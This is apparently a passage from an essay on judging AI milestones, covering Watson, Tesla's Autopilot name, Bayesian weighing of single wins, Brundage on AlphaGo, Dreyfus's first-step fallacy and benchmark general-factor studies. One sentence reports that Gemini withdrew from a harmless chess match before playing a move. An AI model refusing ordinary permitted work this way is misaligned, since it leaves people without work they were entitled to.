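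Watson was better suited to *Jeopardy!* than to medicine. IBM had a huge archive of past clues, each with a short, agreed answer, and Watson could skip a clue when its confidence was low. In cancer care, there are far fewer examples to learn from, specialists disagree about the best treatment, and doctors can't skip difficult patients. A patient's history may also be spread over years of notes in medical shorthand.

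The MD Anderson Cancer Center spent about $62 million on a Watson project that began in 2012, and shelved it before doctors used the software in routine care. University of Texas auditors, who revealed the cost, criticised how the hospital had managed the contracts but explicitly gave no opinion on whether the software worked. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the technology than many reports implied.

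Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did reach hospitals. In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. Doctors had trained the software largely on invented patients, and its advice reflected the preferences of a few specialists at one hospital. In a study of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore, however, its advice matched that of the hospital's specialists 93% of the time. But agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients do any better. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm.

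By then the name Watson covered many products. *Approach 'AI everywhere' with proper skepticism* (2020), a guide for business reporters, describes Watson as a collection of different technologies with different functions. A hospital executive who had watched the quiz show could easily believe she was buying the system that won it.

### Autopilot and other product names

A driver who misunderstands a product name can die as a result. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked 2,005 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without mentioning the manufacturers. All five systems require the driver to watch the road. Of the people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, and 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap. For each of the other names, no more than 33% thought it would be safe to take their hands off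 the wheel.

Because the institute assigned the names at random, the difference must come from the name or from what people already associated with it. "Autopilot" was by far the most famous of the five, so years of news about Tesla may have contributed.

In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users, 53% of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise has a more modest name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads. Drivers evidently judge these systems partly by how the car behaves.

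The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety had 90 people drive with the same system in an experiment. It told one group that the system was called "AutonoDrive" and stressed what it could do, and told the other that it was called "DriveAssist" and stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group expected more of the car. Because the descriptions differed as well as the names, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the name alone.

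Regulators have treated the name of Tesla's Autopilot as part of the danger. In April 2024 the US road safety agency finished an investigation that had reviewed 956 crashes involving Autopilot. It concluded that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and it criticised the name for suggesting that the driver is not in control. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings. In 2025 the Chinese government told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous driving".

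In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for his dropped phone, and his car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. The verdict doesn't establish that the name "Autopilot" caused the crash, because the jury also heard about the car's design and its warnings.

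In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It gave Tesla time to change its marketing before a 30-day ban on sales would begin. In February 2026, the department said Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it dropped the ban. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name.

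### Missed advances and a lost game of chess

Reporters also miss real progress, sometimes in a story they exaggerate. Alibaba's reading program included ELMo, a component that another group had trained on a large body of ordinary text. Without ELMo, the exact-match score of a single copy of the program fell from 80.0% to 77.6% on a development set of questions. ELMo also improved programs for many other language tasks, so its contribution here was news about general progress.

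In October 2018 Google published BERT, a network that took the same idea further. It set records on 11 language tasks after a little extra training for each, and beat the human scores on SQuAD on both measures, with 87.4% for exact match and 93.2% for F1. "Computers read better than humans" would have been a poor headline for BERT too, but BERT was a much bigger advance than the one behind the January headlines. Newspapers that had already said machines had beaten humans had little room to report that difference.

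Failures can produce misleading headlines in the same way. In June 2025, engineer Robert Caruso described on LinkedIn how ChatGPT had lost to *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and Caruso had set the game to its beginner level. ChatGPT mistook rooks for bishops and repeatedly lost track of the pieces. Its replies attributed the errors to the Atari's crude symbols, but it played no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation. News sites around the world reported that a 1970s console had humiliated a leading AI. Microsoft's Copilot lost a similar match the following month, and Google's Gemini withdrew before playing a move.

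The headlines about this match left out most of the same details as the reading headlines. The story was one person's account of one game. The model was GPT-4o, which answers without working through a problem at length, though OpenAI already sold models that do. *Video Chess* is a narrow system like Deep Blue, so the match was between a program built for chess and one built for conversation. Stockfish, a chess program that runs on a phone, beats every human player, so the result doesn't show that AI in general is bad at chess.

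Other general-purpose models did better. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle site held a chess tournament for them. OpenAI's o3 won all four games of the final against xAI's Grok 4. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated that o3 played at about the level of a casual club player. That is far below Stockfish but probably good enough to beat an Atari on its beginner setting.

Caruso's game still showed that GPT-4o could discuss openings fluently but could not remember where the rooks were, which a person with the same fluency could do. Anyone planning to use the model for tasks that require tracking a changing situation had good reason to test it first.

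## What a single win is evidence of

A result on one task can be evidence about abilities beyond that task, though reporters generalized too far from Alibaba's reading score in 2018 and from ChatGPT's lost game of chess in 2025. The evidence is stronger the less likely the result would have been if nothing general had changed. Wet pavement is good evidence of rain on most streets, but not on one where a shopkeeper hoses down the pavement every morning.

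### Bayes' rule and two invented wins

Bayes' rule turns this idea into arithmetic. In words, it considers every way a win could have come about, weighted by probability, and gives the share in which the claim is true. In symbols,

P(G | W) = P(W | G) × P(G) / [P(W | G) × P(G) + P(W | not G) × P(not G)]

- *G* is the claim that general ability has advanced, which here means that a single system can now do many more kinds of task than any system could a few years ago.
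- *W* is the win.
- *P(G)* is the *prior*, the probability of G before anyone hears about the win, and *P(not G)* is 1 minus the prior.
- *P(W | G)* is the probability of the win if G is true, and *P(W | not G)* is its probability if G is false.
- *P(G | W)* is the probability of G after the win.

A win supports the view that AI is one improving technology only to the extent that the win is more likely if that view is true than if AI is a set of separate narrow tools. If the win is equally likely either way, it should not change how probable we think each view is, however impressive it looks.

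The numbers in the following two cases are invented, and both cases start with a prior of 0.3.

In the first case, a well-funded team builds a program for one game. The team wins with probability 0.9 if general ability has advanced, because it has better tools, and with probability 0.6 otherwise, because money and expertise are often enough. Suppose general ability has advanced in 300 out of 1,000 such situations. The team wins in 270 of those and in 420 of the other 700, so general ability has advanced in 270 of the team's 690 wins, or 39%.

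In the second case, a general-purpose model plays the same game without being modified for it. The model wins with probability 0.5 if general ability has advanced and 0.05 if it has not. It therefore wins in 150 of the 300 situations where general ability has advanced and 35 of the 700 where it has not. General ability has advanced in 150 of those 185 wins, or 81%.

| Invented case | Chance of a win if G is true | Chance of a win if G is false | Probability of G after a win | Probability of G after a loss |
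|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team building for one game | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Unmodified general-purpose model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

The model is less likely than the team to win, whether or not general ability has advanced, but its win is much stronger evidence of an advance. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance of a win if general ability has advanced, divided by the chance if it hasn't. This ratio is 1.5 for the team and 10 for the model. A loss by the team would be more informative than a win, because a team with that much money and expertise should usually succeed.

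The 81% figure assumes that we hear about every attempt. Suppose a company tries its model on 20 games and announces only that it won one of them. If general ability has not advanced, and the model has an independent 5% chance of winning each game, it has a 64% chance of winning at least one. If general ability has advanced, at least one win is almost certain. The announcement therefore raises the probability of G from 30% to only 40%, about as much as the specialised team's win does.

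In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that success on a test doesn't reveal how a system succeeded, just as missing cookies don't reveal who took them. He calls benchmarks "of no value" for inferring that general intelligence produced the answers. He is right that success doesn't prove general intelligence, but it can still be evidence for it. Missing cookies cast more suspicion on the child who stayed at home than on the one at school. A test is worthless as evidence only if systems with and without general ability are equally likely to pass it.

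Roitblat is more persuasive about how much of a result comes from people's work. He describes a study of medical diagnosis that compared a language model working alone with doctors, some of whom could use the same model. The researchers spent a long time refining their instructions to the model, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the instructions.

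In the second invented case, if preparation like this raised the model's chance of winning to 0.7 with a general advance and 0.3 without one, the probability of G after a win would be 0.50 instead of 0.81.

### How Brundage discounted AlphaGo

In his 2016 essay, Brundage applied similar reasoning, though without the formula, to AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. He considered the win impressive but argued that nobody could infer general progress from it "without first adjusting for hardware, data, and effort".

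The largest version of AlphaGo used 280 graphics chips (GPUs) and 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs), more computing power than anyone had reported for an earlier Go program. When DeepMind tested the program on different amounts of hardware, its Elo rating rose from about 2,200 with one GPU to well over 3,000 on the large cluster, an improvement from amateur to professional strength due to hardware alone.

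Hardware also affected AlphaGo's apparent lead over its rivals. The single-machine version that DeepMind compared with other programs had eight GPUs and was rated 961 points above Crazy Stone. With one GPU, the lead was only about 270 points, so by this measure the other seven GPUs accounted for roughly 70% of it.

That division of credit is not quite fair, because Crazy Stone had no neural networks for the extra chips to run. A program that can turn more hardware into better play is an advance in itself. Brundage accepted this and took AlphaGo as a sign that its methods would keep improving with more hardware and data.

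He also suggested that human players occupy a fairly small part of the range of possible skill. If DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms on faster machines might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. He found that programs were roughly level with people on Atari games only around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016 their average score was about six times the human level. A headline win over a champion may only mark the point at which steady improvement passes the best human player.

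Brundage could not tell how much AlphaGo depended on its training data from human games. AlphaGo Zero later learned without any, so in hindsight this possible dependence should have counted only slightly against AlphaGo's win as evidence of general progress.

The adjustment for effort most closely resembles the first invented case. Between 15 and 20 people built AlphaGo, while only one or two worked on Facebook's Go program. Brundage compared the project's scale with that of Deep Blue and Watson, and reasoned that a large team of experts ought to make progress on almost any problem they choose. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had won at Go with an unmodified version of DQN, the method it already used for Atari games. Even that would have been evidence of a general method rather than a general system, since DQN had to learn each game separately.

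Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, argued that, other things being equal, a result represents more progress if it took less human tuning, and more still if a non-expert could get it without a graduate student's help. He also recommended tracking several "states of the art" instead of one. For example, the best Go program on an ordinary computer and the best on a huge cluster are both worth tracking, but comparing them mixes the effect of better techniques with the effect of more computing power.

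Brundage then asked whether the win was as sudden as it looked. Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about another decade. But in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and forecast superhuman play in four years, one year too early. Progress had slowed for a while after 2011, so anyone who redid the calculation in early 2015 would probably have chosen a later date.

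If existing trends made a win in 2016 fairly likely, the win was weak evidence that anything new had happened. Experts' surprise adds little to that evidence, because their intuitive forecasts about AI have a poor record.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

People also overrate a win by treating it as the first step toward the goal. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and a pioneer of machine translation, called this the *first-step fallacy*. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) quotes his explanation that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than then getting it to do that thing well.

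Bar-Hillel had seen this happen in his own field, machine translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many thought a complete translation system would soon follow. According to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), American government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years without getting good translations. Bar-Hillel concluded that the researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the easy ones.

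Bar-Hillel's example from chess was that a program's good opening moves don't show that it will play the rest of the game well. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports that the day before he planned to present it at a 1967 conference, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program that played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted his mistake and later went to MIT to play against the program.

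The program made each of its early moves within about a second, all of them from the chess books. On the tenth move, Bar-Hillel deliberately played a move no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. The opening moves had been poor evidence of skill because a program that had merely stored them would have played them too. A position outside the books was a better test because only a program that could work out good moves was likely to play it well.

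Bar-Hillel had warned that the later steps would be harder, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus questioned whether the early ones led to the goal at all. He argued that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps like it will eventually reach the goal, and that without such a reason they could even be "strides in the opposite direction".

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) traces the better-known version, which has a monkey instead of a man, to Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer. The monkey does get a few metres closer to the moon, but getting beyond the top of the tree takes a different technique rather than more effort.

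In the analogy, a monkey will climb a tree whether or not anyone can ever reach the moon, so by Bayes' rule the climb doesn't change the probability of a moon landing. If the prior was 0.3, it is still 0.3, and the climb is evidence neither for nor against the landing. The first-step fallacy therefore shows that narrow work need not lead to general ability, not that it never will.

Dreyfus's analogy between AI progress and climbing a tree to reach the moon seems to prove more than it does because everyone already knows that trees don't reach the moon. In 1965, nobody knew which AI techniques would stop producing progress, and two of Dreyfus's examples turned out differently than the analogy suggests.

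Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and that one well-known program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. He thought that good players sense which part of the board matters before they calculate anything, and that programs that relied on counting out moves would fail because they lacked this sense. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by counting out moves. So the early chess programs were a first step towards a champion, though that champion was still a narrow system. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that this would take ten years, but it took 40. Bar-Hillel's milder warning fits this history better than Dreyfus's.

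The other was translation, where the early approach of using dictionaries and hand-written grammar did not develop into good translation programs. Translation improved when researchers switched to neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Bar-Hillel had allowed for this possibility, since he doubted that any machine could consistently translate well unless it could learn in a sophisticated sense.

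Dreyfus did have a separate argument for "never", or at least for "not with these machines". He believed that people draw on a background awareness of their situation that programmers could not turn into explicit rules, and wrote that major progress on some kinds of task "must await computers of an entirely different sort". In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long reply from 1968, Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The argument about background awareness has to be judged separately from the story of the monkey, which doesn't support it.

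Mitchell's three examples of achievements that people have called first steps are Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue and Watson fit her argument, since neither became the basis of a more general system. GPT-3 fits it less well, because it was already a general-purpose model and its successors can do far more kinds of task. But anyone who said in 2020 that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence was guessing without much evidence, even if the guess turned out well.

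### When many systems improve together

An important objection to Kaplan's argument is that very different systems can depend on the same improving inputs, so that many wins together are evidence of a shared, improving technology, while one win is not. Mitchell, who warns against reading too much into single achievements, also writes that deep neural networks were behind all the major AI advances of the previous decade, including speech recognition, translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. She credits huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods with making these networks practical.

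Brundage makes a similar point about GPUs, which sped up progress in several areas of AI. Faster hardware lets engineers train larger networks and researchers try more ideas in the same time. He cites a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace of several areas of computing, which found that the gains from better algorithms were 50 to about 100 percent as large as the gains from better hardware.

Computer Go showed the same pattern on a small scale. In the months before AlphaGo's victory became public, the tiny Facebook team used neural networks to raise its program by two or three amateur grades. Another program, Zen, also improved, reportedly for the same reason. AlphaGo's jump looks smaller because its rivals were already catching up, but the simultaneous gains by separate teams strengthen the case that neural networks were improving Go programs generally.

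The same formula can show how much many wins add. In another invented example, shared inputs have improved with probability 0.6. General ability has advanced with probability 0.5 if they have improved and 0 if they have not, so the prior probability of a general advance is still 0.3. Each specialised team wins its own contest with probability 0.9 if the inputs have improved and 0.375 if they have not. One win then changes the probability of a general advance by the same amount as in the first example.

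| Wins by separate specialised teams | Probability that shared inputs have improved | Probability that general ability has advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Five wins make it almost certain that something the teams share has improved, so they are strong evidence against Kaplan's unstated assumption that the tools have no common source of improvement. But the probability that general ability has advanced can't rise above 0.50, however many specialised teams win. Once the shared inputs are clearly better, another win by a specialised team is just as likely with or without a general advance.

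Treating the five wins as independent evidence of a general advance would wrongly give 0.76, because it would count the same evidence five times.

A different kind of evidence could raise the probability above the limit. If an unmodified general-purpose model then also won, with the same chances as before, the probability of a general advance would rise from 0.50 to 0.91.

Brundage gives a practical reason for this limit. One system may be good at language and another at vision, but that doesn't mean anyone can combine the two abilities in a program that does a customer service worker's job.

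What a win shows also depends on why the team had more of an input such as computing power. Cheaper chips let every team afford more of it, while a company that buys 280 GPUs for a Go program helps only that program. Brundage's discount for hardware applies mainly to this project-specific spending. A win is evidence of a shared improvement only if it would have been less likely without that improvement, and a very large budget can produce a win with or without it.

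### The AI effect

Sceptics can discount a win too much. The *AI effect* is the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. A sceptic with this habit says before the win that no machine could do the task without general intelligence, which puts P(W | not G) close to zero, and afterwards that any fast computer could have done it, which puts P(W | not G) close to one. If he revises the probability this way after every result, he never has to change his mind.

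The meaning of the label "AI" is unstable. In *The Natural Stupidity of Artificial Intelligence*, Noll (2018) points out that a modern jetliner can fly itself and asks whether that is artificial intelligence. He also describes work that later gained the label. When computers at Bell Labs composed music and made pictures in the 1960s, people thought of the programmers as the intelligent ones, but the same approach to making music is now called AI.

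But sometimes the sceptic has learned that a task didn't require general intelligence. According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require it. The programs that won did so by searching a tree of moves. Roitblat attributes the complaint about moving the goalposts to the historian Pamela McCorduck, and replies that solving a problem doesn't show that a system used general intelligence to solve it.

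This is a fair reply about chess. People can inspect Deep Blue's design, and it contains nothing that would help with another task, so it would be silly to ignore the design out of loyalty to an old prediction.

The sceptic still has to admit that his prediction was wrong. If he was sure that chess required general intelligence, and was later just as sure about Go and translation, he is bad at telling which tasks require it. He should be less confident about the next task, and other people should give his confidence less weight.

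To avoid the AI effect, a sceptic has to say what would change his mind before the result arrives. If he can't name any such result, he isn't drawing his conclusion from the evidence. He should specify the task, the score that would count as success, and how much preparation, computing power and human help he will allow. He should also say which ways of winning would not impress him. If he would dismiss a chess program that searches millions of positions, he should say so before it wins. He should give rough values for P(W | G) and P(W | not G), so that others can work out how far a success ought to move him. By giving these values, he also commits himself to treating a failure as evidence against a general advance, as the last column of the first table shows.

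Dreyfus's remark about "computers of an entirely different sort", for example, is too imprecise to settle whether neural networks prove him wrong. Neural networks now do some of what he thought conventional programs could not. His critics can say that they are just more software, since they run on digital computers. His defenders can reply that they are the different sort of machine, since he noted in 1972 that a digital computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that this would not be the kind of program Simon and his colleagues had in mind.

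By contrast, Togelius and his colleagues set a clear challenge in advance, and Brundage also made clear beforehand what would make him think better of AlphaGo's methods. Once DeepMind had met Brundage's conditions, he could not easily have claimed that they didn't count.

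## Whether today's models share one improving ability

Several companies now sell general-purpose models like the one in the second invented example, and each new version usually beats the last at mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These shared gains look like the improvement of a single ability, but a company could also produce them by working on each subject separately.

### One network for many tasks

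A large language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The training procedure gives the network part of a passage and adjusts the weights to make the word that actually comes next more likely. This skill is broader than it seems, because people can phrase many tasks as a text to continue. A model that correctly continues "The capital of Peru is" has answered a geography question. If the text is an English sentence followed by "In French:", a good continuation is a translation.

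*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis on what benchmarks measure, describes how researchers came to rely on the idea that models share one general ability. In 2018, one group proposed rewriting many language tasks, including summarising, as plain-text questions and answers. A year later, another group found that larger models trained on internet text seemed to get better at all of these tasks.

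The transformer, designed for translation, made much larger models practical because it lets chips process the words of a passage in parallel, which speeds up training. Before 2017, the computing power used to train language models grew tenfold about every five years, according to Kearns. Since then it has grown tenfold every 1.2 years. Over six years, the earlier rate gives a 16-fold increase and the later one a 100,000-fold increase.

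AI companies were willing to pay for this because the results were predictable. If they increase the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power in the right proportions, the network's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve called a *scaling law*.

Google released Gemini 3 with a table of 19 varied benchmarks on which the model had the best score, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes. In 2017, a company would have needed many separately trained networks to produce a similar table.

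Kaplan accepts that the new systems are much more general than their predecessors. In *This is gonna change everything*, an interview on Huawei's website, he said that a system trained on trillions of words becomes, "in a way, generally intelligent". He attributed the breakthrough to a couple of technical advances combined with much more computing power.

Kaplan's second claim was that the celebrated achievements do not add up to one improving technology. He no longer seems to apply it to generative AI, and he presents this as a change in the technology rather than a correction of his essay. He still holds his first claim, that machines are not on a path to having ambitions of their own, and told Publishers Weekly that these systems "don't want anything".

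A model that uses the same weights for every task is a single system, but this doesn't explain how it got better. Its scores may have risen across many tasks because a general ability improved, or because developers gave it specific training for each task.

### How to measure a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explains this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies Spearman's method to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in the scores, typically 40–60% in people.

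The calculation has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column so that all the benchmarks have the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. It is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
4. Find the weighted total of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This total is the *first principal component*. Its variance, divided by the combined variance of all the columns, is the share that it accounts for.

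Here is an invented table of scores:

| Model | Maths | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Models' scores in maths and programming have a correlation of 0.85, those in maths and science 0.80, and those in programming and science 0.71. The first principal component accounts for 86% of the variance in these scores. One number per model therefore captures most of the differences between models, even though model A beats model B at science and model C beats model D at programming.

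If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation, r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Each rescaled column has a variance of 1, so the K columns have a combined variance of K. When all the correlations equal the same positive number r, the best total gives every column a weight of 1/√K. The variance of this total is 1 + (K − 1) × r, because each column contributes its own variance and also varies with the K − 1 others. Dividing by K gives the total's share of the combined variance.

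With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0, the share is 1/5, or 20%. With a correlation of 0.73, it is (1 + 4 × 0.73) / 5, or 78%.

The 20% matters for reading published results because one component is always the largest, even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. With few benchmarks, its share of the variance is bound to be fairly large.

The rescaling also removes information about how good the models are. Subtracting 20 points from every programming score in the table would leave the correlations unchanged. A strong general factor means that models that are better at one task also tend to be better at the others, but each model's ability can still vary from task to task.

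### Shares from half to nine-tenths

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the models, was 0.73. Epoch AI also reported that benchmarks in different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as those in the same subject. The two medians were 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch AI is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which group.

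Epoch AI limited its component analysis to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Every benchmark had a positive weight, and the weights were fairly similar, as expected of a general factor. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. This may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

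*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed a larger sample of 156 models, using their scores on ten widely used benchmarks. It applied factor analysis, which is closely related to the method above. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores, and all ten benchmarks were strongly related to it.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, writing short programs and graduate-level science. He also grouped the models by period and repeated the analysis without the science benchmark.

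| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is the reason for Krakauer's title. He suggests that early in this period companies were all making their models larger in much the same way, which improved every skill at once. Later models such as o1 reason for longer, which helps more with competition maths than with recalling facts, so the scores no longer rose together.

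That is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that he has too few models to confirm a second factor statistically.

The fall could also have happened because some of Krakauer's four benchmarks had become easy for leading models by late 2024. He notes that a benchmark stops being useful for this purpose when the leading models all score near the top, because their scores hardly vary. When he kept the older models in the sample and added the newer ones in order of release, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

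### Why the factor may look too strong

Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Similarly, models' scores on different benchmarks can rise together because newer models do better on both. Epoch AI gives the example of a test whose results range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Those two models would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

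In Krakauer's data, a model's release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. If the figure were 60% on all five, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, every pair would have a correlation of 0.6, and the formula would give the first component a share of 68%. A study could therefore report a share that high even if the benchmarks shared only a tendency for newer models to do better.

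To check this, Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark and analysed what was left: how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. If the trend had been the only connection between the benchmarks, the share should have fallen close to the 20% minimum, allowing for some chance variation in a sample of 19. So models that were ahead of the trend on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others.

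The models that were ahead on most tests may have been ahead because they were bigger. Companies often release a large model together with a small, cheap version that does worse on nearly everything. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies of models' test scores mostly reflects model size, which has no close equivalent in tests of people. In a 2025 analysis that treated size as a separate influence on the models' abilities, the dominant factor disappeared.

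The factor can still be real. If adding weights and training improves almost every skill, then size is the kind of common source of improvement that Kaplan's argument left out. But a factor that mainly reflects size is weaker evidence that the models have one general skill they could apply to an unfamiliar task.

Shared training data has a similar effect. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model trained on more of this text may improve at chemistry, history and programming together because the text covers all three. Psychologists have had the same argument about people for more than a century. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can rise and fall together without a single general ability, if the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

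The choice of benchmarks matters too. At least eight of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component test maths, science or programming. AI companies know these benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them, whereas people usually take intelligence tests without years of preparation by someone who has seen similar questions.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on a less familiar test can have little relation to their scores on standard benchmarks. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. The models' overall results on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their results on Raven's matrices shown as pictures had a correlation of only 0.09. With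 so few models, neither figure is precise. Still, a study with more tests like the picture puzzles would probably find a weaker general factor.

### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which it calls "deep" and "contingent".

In the deep version, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Companies can improve a model only by raising this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent version, there are many independent abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so companies work on all the abilities at once.

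If the contingent version is right, a single network still contains something like Kaplan's collection of unrelated tools. The customer gets one product that can do more than the last one, but the company would have had to make each improvement separately, and success at programming would be little evidence of whether the next version will be better at law.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether models share one improving ability or have separate skills that improve together, so a large first principal component in those scores cannot settle the question. The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general progress. AlphaGo was superb at Go and useless for anything else. But when large language models first became popular, training them to predict ordinary web text was enough for them to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

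Epoch AI also examined the variation that the first component leaves out. The second component gave high weights to *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, such as operating a computer or building a factory in a video game. It gave negative weights to benchmarks for video, images and very hard maths. Claude models had the five highest scores on this component, and OpenAI models had the five lowest.

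Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on programming and agentic tasks. Its models did very well at these but were not exceptional at advanced maths. This slightly favours the contingent version, because if models had only one ability to improve, Anthropic's work on programming should have made Claude equally strong at maths.

Epoch AI treats this finding as weak evidence, because the second component was only borderline significant and accounted for far less of the variance than the first. It considers the companies' spending better evidence. They are investing heavily in specialised practice material for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if one kind of training improved everything. Even so, material bought for accountancy might also help with law.

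Krakauer looked for hidden specialisation using a different method. He subtracted the first component from the scores of his 19 models and calculated the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was −0.24. He interprets this as evidence that the general factor was hiding trade-offs between skills.

Krakauer's average correlation of −0.24 is poor evidence of trade-offs, because removing the first component makes the remaining correlations negative. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation with each other, the remaining correlations are exactly −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. We should therefore expect an average of about −0.24 even without specialisation.

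Among the ten pairs, competition maths and graduate-level science still had a correlation of 0.59 after the subtraction, and school maths and short programs had one of 0.53. So there may be one cluster of tasks that need long reasoning and another that need reliable step-by-step work. In the 2024 models, however, the correlation between competition maths and science had almost vanished.

A more direct test would be a new benchmark of something unusual that no company had prepared for. If models with a high general score did best on it, that would favour the deep version. But outsiders don't know what the companies have trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this when it appeared, but its format soon became public.

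If the deep version is right, future progress in one subject should bring progress in others without companies paying to train models on those too. Under the contingent version, models can keep improving in every subject only as long as companies can afford to train them on each one.

### What training on mathematics does for other subjects

Researchers can test the two explanations by training a model in one subject and measuring its performance in others. Most of these experiments concern the later stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text. At this stage, developers often use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to problems with clear solutions, such as maths problems. Training on maths should also improve the model's programming, logic and conversation if they all depend on one underlying ability, but only its maths if the abilities are separate.

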